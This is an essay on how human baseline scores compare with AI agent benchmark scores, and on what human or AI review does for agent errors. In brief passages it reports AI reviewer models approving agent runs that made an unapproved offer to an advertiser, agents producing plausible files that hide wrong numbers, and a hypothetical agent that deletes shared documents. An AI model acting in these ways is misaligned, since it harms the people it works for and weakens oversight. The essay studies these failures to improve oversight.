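A human score averaged over short and long tasks hides the decline in scores as tasks get longer. If half of a benchmark's tasks are short edits and half are long workflows, for example, the average doesn't show how much lower people score on the workflows.

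| | People | Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short edits | 85% | 98% | −13 points |
| Long workflows | 75% | 62% | +13 points |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The overall gap of zero doesn't hold for short tasks or for long ones, and it depends on the mix of the two. If 80% of the tasks were short, the agent would lead by about 8 points, and if 80% were long, people would lead by about as much. A company that wants an agent for its month-end workflow needs the agent's score on long tasks and the human score as well, because people often fail at long tasks too, as they did in METR's software tests.

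### Reading a gap in both directions

A positive gap is weak evidence that an agent is unreliable. Suppose people solve 80 of 100 tasks and an agent solves 70. The agent marks 33 of its answers as doubtful, including 28 of the 30 it got wrong. Of the 67 answers it gives without a warning, only two are wrong, or 3%. If people mark none of their answers as doubtful, 20% of the answers they give without a warning are wrong. An office using the agent would have to redo the 33 marked tasks, but it could trust the other 67 answers more than the human ones.

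The gap may also come from a few failures, such as Gemini's zero on PowerPoint speaker notes, that lower the average on every run but are easy to avoid. A company can, for example, send files with speaker notes to a person.

Few agents recognize nearly all of their own mistakes, though, and Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability had not noticeably improved on GAIA. Until an agent's warnings have been tested on similar work, a company has no good reason to assume they will catch 28 errors out of 30.

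Parity is equally weak evidence that an agent is safe to leave unchecked. If people and an agent both score 80%, each gets one result in five wrong, and the score doesn't show which ones or how much damage they do. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both score 80%, one that sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder and another that sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. People and agents also tend to fail on different questions, as they did on MADQA, so an office used to catching human mistakes may not be looking for the agent's.

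Even a large lead over people doesn't show that an agent is reliable. Barres and colleagues had professionals work through some of the same simulated days. On eight tasks, people working alone passed everything on 6.2% of their workdays, while Astra 6.2 did so on 54.0% of its runs. The people were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times too fast, so their score is a minimum. But even if the 48-point lead were entirely real, an agent that fails at something on 46% of its runs is not reliable enough to deal with a company's customers unsupervised. Similarly, some models win most blind comparisons with professionals on GDPval, but that doesn't show that their worst work is acceptable.

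The agents' lead also varied with the kind of work. On a larger set of workdays, some with an AI assistant, people passed 69% of the checks on technical matters and the average agent passed 95%. On checks of discretion and fairness, such as keeping a secret, people passed 56% and the average agent 57%. An overall score would not show that people and agents nearly tied on discretion and fairness, where mistakes are hardest to undo.

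### How consistent people are

Human workers can also be variable or steady, like the two agents, but benchmarks rarely show which kind produced the baseline. Baseliners usually attempt each task once. OfficeQA's annotators did answer the same questions twice, but they had the exact pages the second time, so the results don't measure consistency. Without repeated attempts, researchers can't calculate a human pass^3 to compare with an agent's.

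Few studies have had people repeat document work under the same conditions, and the clearest examples come from medicine. In *Examining intra-rater and inter-rater response agreement*, a study of an asthma program, ten people extracted facts from 110 medical charts twice. They matched their own earlier entries 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.81, but individual rates ranged from 79% to 98%. A few careful workers would therefore give a misleading idea of how consistent people are in general.

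Suppose a person is right on 80% of yes-or-no entries and, when asked twice, gives the same answer on 93% of them. On the other 7%, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so the person is right both times on 76.5% of entries (80% minus half of 7%). The variable agent would be right both times on 64% and the steady agent on 80%, so on single facts, people like this would be much closer to the steady agent.

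Agreement could be much lower on longer tasks. If a task needed ten chart entries, and each had an independent 93% chance of matching, all ten would match only 48% of the time. So it would be unfair to compare 93% agreement on single entries with an agent's pass^3 on whole workdays.

Results vary more between people than when one person repeats the work. In *German dentists’ websites on periodontitis have low quality of information*, a researcher who reassessed 20 websites after two weeks had a reliability of 0.92 with their own earlier results, but only 0.62 with a second researcher's. An office that assigns the same kind of report to whoever is free already has this variation between people. An agent whose answers change from run to run may be no worse than that arrangement, but it would be worse than having the same experienced person do the report every month.

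Human consistency is hard to measure because people who repeat a task may remember their first attempt. In *Intra-Rater and Inter-Rater Reliability of a Medical Record Abstraction Study*, Gianinazzi, Rueegg and colleagues (2015) had one person extract data from patients' records at two times. They compared both sets with a gold standard to see whether the person had learned in between. They note that studies based on medical records rarely report reliability. Comparable studies in which people build or edit the same spreadsheet twice are hard to find.

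People's reliability would be quick to test on short questions. People took 3.3 minutes per question on MADQA, so having five people each repeat 20 questions after a few weeks would take about five and a half hours in total. Repeating the seven-hour tasks in GDPval would take far longer, and people would be more likely to remember them.

### What review does for human and agent errors

The usual reply is that people make mistakes too, and organizations manage them by review. A manager reads the report, a second accountant checks the workbook, and nobody expects one person's first attempt to be perfect. On this view, an agent that matches people can take their place in the same process. Rabanser and colleagues partly agree. They say AI coding assistants are widely used, despite being far from reliable, because people review their output. They also say an agent that succeeds 90% of the time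 may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own.

A human baseline of 80% usually describes people whose work nobody has checked. If an office normally reviews work before sending it out, matching 80% only shows that the agent is as accurate as a person's first draft. The fair comparison for an unsupervised agent is the accuracy of the whole human process, including review.

How much review improves accuracy depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If an agent is right on a share a of its tasks and the reviewer catches a share d of the wrong ones, the share still wrong is

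(1 − a) × (1 − d).

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 students, working alone, look for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. They caught 63%, even though the study took steps to prevent hasty checking. At that rate, review would reduce an agent's error rate from 20% of tasks to 7.4%. Reducing it to 1% would require a reviewer who catches 95% of the errors, or an agent that is right 97.3% of the time with a reviewer who still catches 63%. Professional reviewers may do better than students, and a wrong task may contain several errors, which gives the reviewer more chances to notice one.

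Agent errors may be harder to catch than human errors. A tired person leaves gaps, misspellings and half-finished tables that suggest where to look. The agents in DocOps left files that opened normally and showed believable numbers. A reviewer who only reads the printed page would miss a typed number where there should be a formula.

Running an agent again is a cheap way to check its work, but it only catches errors that vary between runs. If the variable agent does each task three times, all three runs will succeed on 51.2% of tasks, all will fail on 0.8%, and the results will be mixed on the other 48%. When each task has one right answer, a person who correctly settles every disagreement would leave at most 0.8% of tasks wrong. If the steady agent's mistakes are as consistent as its successes, it would give the same wrong answers every time, and repetition would catch none of them. So the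 agent with the worse pass^3 can be the better choice for an office that can afford three runs and a reviewer. This works for calculations and drafts but not for sent emails, which take effect on the first run.

Feedback helps agents fix some of their mistakes, but not all. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry a failed task up to five times, with a simulated user explaining what was wrong after each failure. Pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 63.2% for the GPT-5 agent and from 61.2% to 70.6% for Claude. Without specific feedback, retries raised it to only 55.7% and 66.8%. The simulated user could see from the scoring results whether a task had failed, which no office reviewer can do. Even with this help, the agents didn't succeed every time on about 30% or more of the tasks.

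An AI reviewer is fast, but it can miss the same mistakes the agent does unless someone tells it what counts as a mistake. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without giving them the list of checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. The fifth objected to 69% but also rejected 30% of the good ones. When the models read the two runs with the unapproved offer to the advertiser, they approved both every time, and in many of their explanations they described the offer and called it acceptable. The benchmark's own AI judge, which did have the list, agreed with human reviewers on 93% of its decisions.

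People in the same study also judged their own work poorly, overestimating their scores by 27 points on average. Their estimates were unrelated to their actual scores. So asking the person who worked with the assistant whether the result is right is a poor substitute for a separate check.

Review also has to happen before an action takes effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes describing each agent by how much it may do alone, where it works, which actions it may take and what limits it. At one level of autonomy, a person approves every important action. At the next, the agent does the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure, which works only if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. At the highest level, the agent acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. The draft defines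 reliability as staying within those limits. It rules out any agent that fails a safety requirement, even if the agent's average performance is high.

An approval step can also fail to catch any errors. Hsu and colleagues say that a claim of human oversight fails if the logs show people accepting whatever the agent proposes. Reviewers may become more likely to do this as agents improve, because someone who has approved 200 correct reports in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer is careless or the agent is excellent. An organization could find out with Panko's method, by putting known errors into some of the agent's reports and counting how many the reviewers catch.
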